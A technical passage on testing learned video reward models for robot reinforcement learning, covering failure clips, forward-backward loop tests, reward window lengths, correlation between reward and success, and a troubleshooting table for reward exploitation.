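Larger tests confirm that a model can order the frames of successful attempts correctly and still fail to recognize failures. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) paired successful attempts with failed ones and counted how often the successful one had the higher score at the end. They tested 17 models without task-specific examples, including TOPReward, which scores a video by how likely a vision-language model is to answer that the task is complete. The larger version of TOPReward had the third-highest VOC, 0.94, but scored the successful attempt higher in only 60%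 of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared human judgments of real robot attempts with each model's total reward over the whole attempt. The total is a better test of a reward than the last frame, because the agent maximizes the total. Three general-purpose reward models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. When a robot spilled nuts beside a plate, the reward from two of the models kept rising. None of the three was a ranker trained on a single task, but Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to training data made up mostly of successes, and a frame ranker is trained only on successes.

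For a drawer, a useful set of failures would include:

- stopping just short of the handle
- gripping the handle without pulling
- making the pulling motion beside it
- opening the wrong drawer
- blocking the camera

Someone can record these by steering the arm by remote control. The comparison should use the actual reward formula and clips of equal length.

Yang, Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison by dividing the total reward of a failed cloth-folding attempt by that of a successful one. They scored all models the same way, giving one point whenever a model's progress estimate reached a new high. The ratio was 0.50 for RARM and between 0.82 and 0.97 for four other models. Without the threshold that rejects weak matches, RARM's ratio rose to about 1.89, so the failure earned more than the success. These results come from a single pair of attempts, and the ideal ratio isn't zero,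 since a failed fold can include real progress. The ratio also doesn't work for log p, which is always negative. A success totaling −15 and a failure totaling −30 have a ratio of 2 even though the success did better, so the difference between the totals is a safer measure.

Recovery from a mistake is even harder to score. Liu, Du and colleagues recorded robots making an error and then ignoring it, fixing it, or trying and failing to fix it. The score should fall at the error, rise during a repair and fall again if the repair fails. The best model got the whole pattern right in 39% of cases. Several models raised their scores during a repair more reliably than they lowered them when the repair failed, so an agent trained on such a score could earn reward for failed repairs.

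A reward can also undervalue good behavior. Maksyuta and colleagues applied game-video scorers to levels that were not in the scorers' training data. One gave a high reward of 0.66 to a character that walked into a dead end, and another gave only 0.15 to clear progress in front of a moving background. The test set should therefore include some successes that look different from the demonstrations.

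This check covers only the failures that someone thought to record. The agent will fail in other ways during reinforcement learning, so the check is worth repeating with those failures after the first few hours of practice.

### Clips played forwards and backwards

In a successful video, progress and elapsed time rise together. Playing the video forwards and then backwards separates them, because the scene returns to its starting state while the clip keeps running. Liu, Du and colleagues used this in a measure called Cycle-VOC, which averages how well the score rises in the first half and falls in the second. The larger TOPReward model had a VOC of 0.94 but a Cycle-VOC of only 0.25. If its forward half did as well as before, its backward half must have contributed about −0.43, so the score mostly kept rising while the task was being undone.

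A ranker that receives one frame at a time can't make this mistake. It gives a frame the same score whether the video plays forwards or backwards, so its Cycle-VOC equals its VOC. For example, LIV compares single images with a description of the task, and it got 0.083 on both measures in the *RoboValue* results. The test won't detect a ranker that relies on a wall clock, because the clock's hands also run backwards in the reversed video.

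The test is more useful for models that take several frames and for rewards computed over a stretch of time. Maksyuta and colleagues used it on Rank-Then-Act's reward, which depends on whether a window of recent frames appears to be in the right order. They took two expert videos, one of opening a door and one of crossing a maze, inserted a section that ran forwards and backwards, and then let each video continue to the goal. They summed the reward using windows of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 seconds and the full video.

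With one-second windows, the total kept rising through the loop. With windows of three to five seconds, it correctly leveled off or fell. Longer windows gave almost no reward in either direction. The total rose sharply with all window lengths once the video went on to reach the goal.

The one-second result probably occurs because the scorer receives the oldest frame in the window as its reference. Over one second, a closing door moves away from that frame as steadily as an opening door does, so the model can order either sequence. A long window contains both directions of movement, which cancel out.

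Whether the same scorer passed therefore depended only on the window length, so the test should use the length planned for training. Two videos are too few to establish a general rule, but agents trained on one level of the puzzle game Catrap showed a similar pattern. They succeeded 73% of the time with windows of five steps and 100% of the time with windows of 15 or 25.

Rank2Reward's log p reward needs a slightly different test because it depends on the level of progress. Moving back and forth never earns more than staying at the best frame of the loop. The greater risk is that the agent stops partway, so the test clip should be a half-finished attempt with its last frame repeated. The clip's total reward should be well below that of a completed attempt of the same length.

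### Reward and success during training

Once training starts, three numbers are worth recording at regular intervals: the average of log p, the average of the discriminator's term α[log D − log(1 − D)], and the share of test attempts that succeed. Success must be measured independently of the learned reward, for example by a simulator's own signal, a sensor or a person watching. It must also be measured over enough attempts, because with only 20, a policy that succeeds half the time can easily show a success rate anywhere from 30% to 70%.

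Yang and colleagues freeze the ranker, so the average of log p means the same thing throughout training. The discriminator's term doesn't, because the discriminator keeps learning. Suppose a robot gets much better at opening a drawer while the discriminator gets better at recognizing its frames:

| | Success | Average log p | Average log odds | Total reward per step, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
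| Early | 20% | −0.40 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Late | 90% | −0.15 | −2.5 | −0.65 |

The total reward falls even though the policy has improved, because progress rises but the penalty grows faster. Someone who plotted only the total, and not the separate terms, would conclude that training had gone wrong.

The designer can test the current reward by keeping a fixed set of recorded successes and failures and rescoring them all at regular intervals, so that the same version of the discriminator scores every attempt in a given round. If the failures start to outscore the successes, the reward has become misleading, regardless of the training curve.

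Maksyuta and colleagues measured how closely reward and success moved together on three levels of Catrap. After each training update, they recorded the average total reward and pass@5, which normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. They computed the Pearson correlation between the two over training.

| Reward | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-Then-Act | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
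| Rank2Reward | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

With Rank-Then-Act, a rising reward was a useful sign that the agent was succeeding more often, especially on the first two levels, but with Rank2Reward it carried almost no information about success. Agents could still learn from Rank2Reward's reward, and on level 2 they did slightly better than agents trained on the true success signal.

A discriminator that changes during training could explain this combination. As it adapts to the agent, it can give less reward for the same behavior than it did earlier, so the total no longer tracks success. But Maksyuta and colleagues don't say whether they kept Rank2Reward's discriminator in the games. If they didn't, the low correlations are evidence against the ranker itself.

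The correlations can also be strong simply because reward and success both rise during training, even if the reward doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones made at the same stage. If success hardly changes, the reward has little to correlate with, and Rank2Reward ended at 20% success on level 4 in every run. According to the text, the figures also come from each method's best run, but the table's caption refers to five seeds.

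Reward that rises while success stays flat is a common sign of exploitation, but it can also occur when the agent is making real progress. In another experiment by Maksyuta and colleagues, each episode was only as long as one reward window, which was too short to finish the level. The agent learned to make progress and earned more reward, but never succeeded. When they started new episodes from the end of the best previous one, the success rate became high. Watching a few high-reward attempts usually shows whether the agent is exploiting the reward or making progress.

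| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises on video of an idle scene | A clock, changing light or a moving camera | Cover the clock, record at different times of day, vary crops and brightness in training |
| Failures score as high as successes | The ranker follows the arm and ignores the object, or the camera can't show the difference | Move the camera closer to the object, train on real failures, withhold reward for weak matches |
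| Total reward rises on a clip that loops | The window is too short, or losses cost less than gains earn | Lengthen the window, subtract as much for a loss as for the matching gain |
| The order is right but log p is flat late in the task | The ranking scores have spread too far | Divide the scores by a constant before computing p |
| Log p rises, success stays flat and the discriminator's term falls | The agent has found unfamiliar frames that the ranker overrates | Raise α, train the discriminator on more recent frames |
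| Log p rises, success stays flat and the discriminator's term holds steady | The agent stops at a stage that looks like the expert's, or rollouts are too short | Add a success signal, lengthen the rollouts |
| The discriminator is almost always right and the agent doesn't improve | It recognizes the lighting, the background or a human hand | Match the camera, lighting and robot to the videos, clip the log odds |
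| Total reward falls while success rises | The discriminator has improved, or the agent holds the finished state longer than the videos do | Judge the policy by success, repeat each video's last frame in the discriminator's data |
| Success or true return falls after early gains | The penalty now falls on good behavior, or the discriminator has memorized the videos | Go back to the best saved policy, update the discriminator less often, test it on unseen expert videos |
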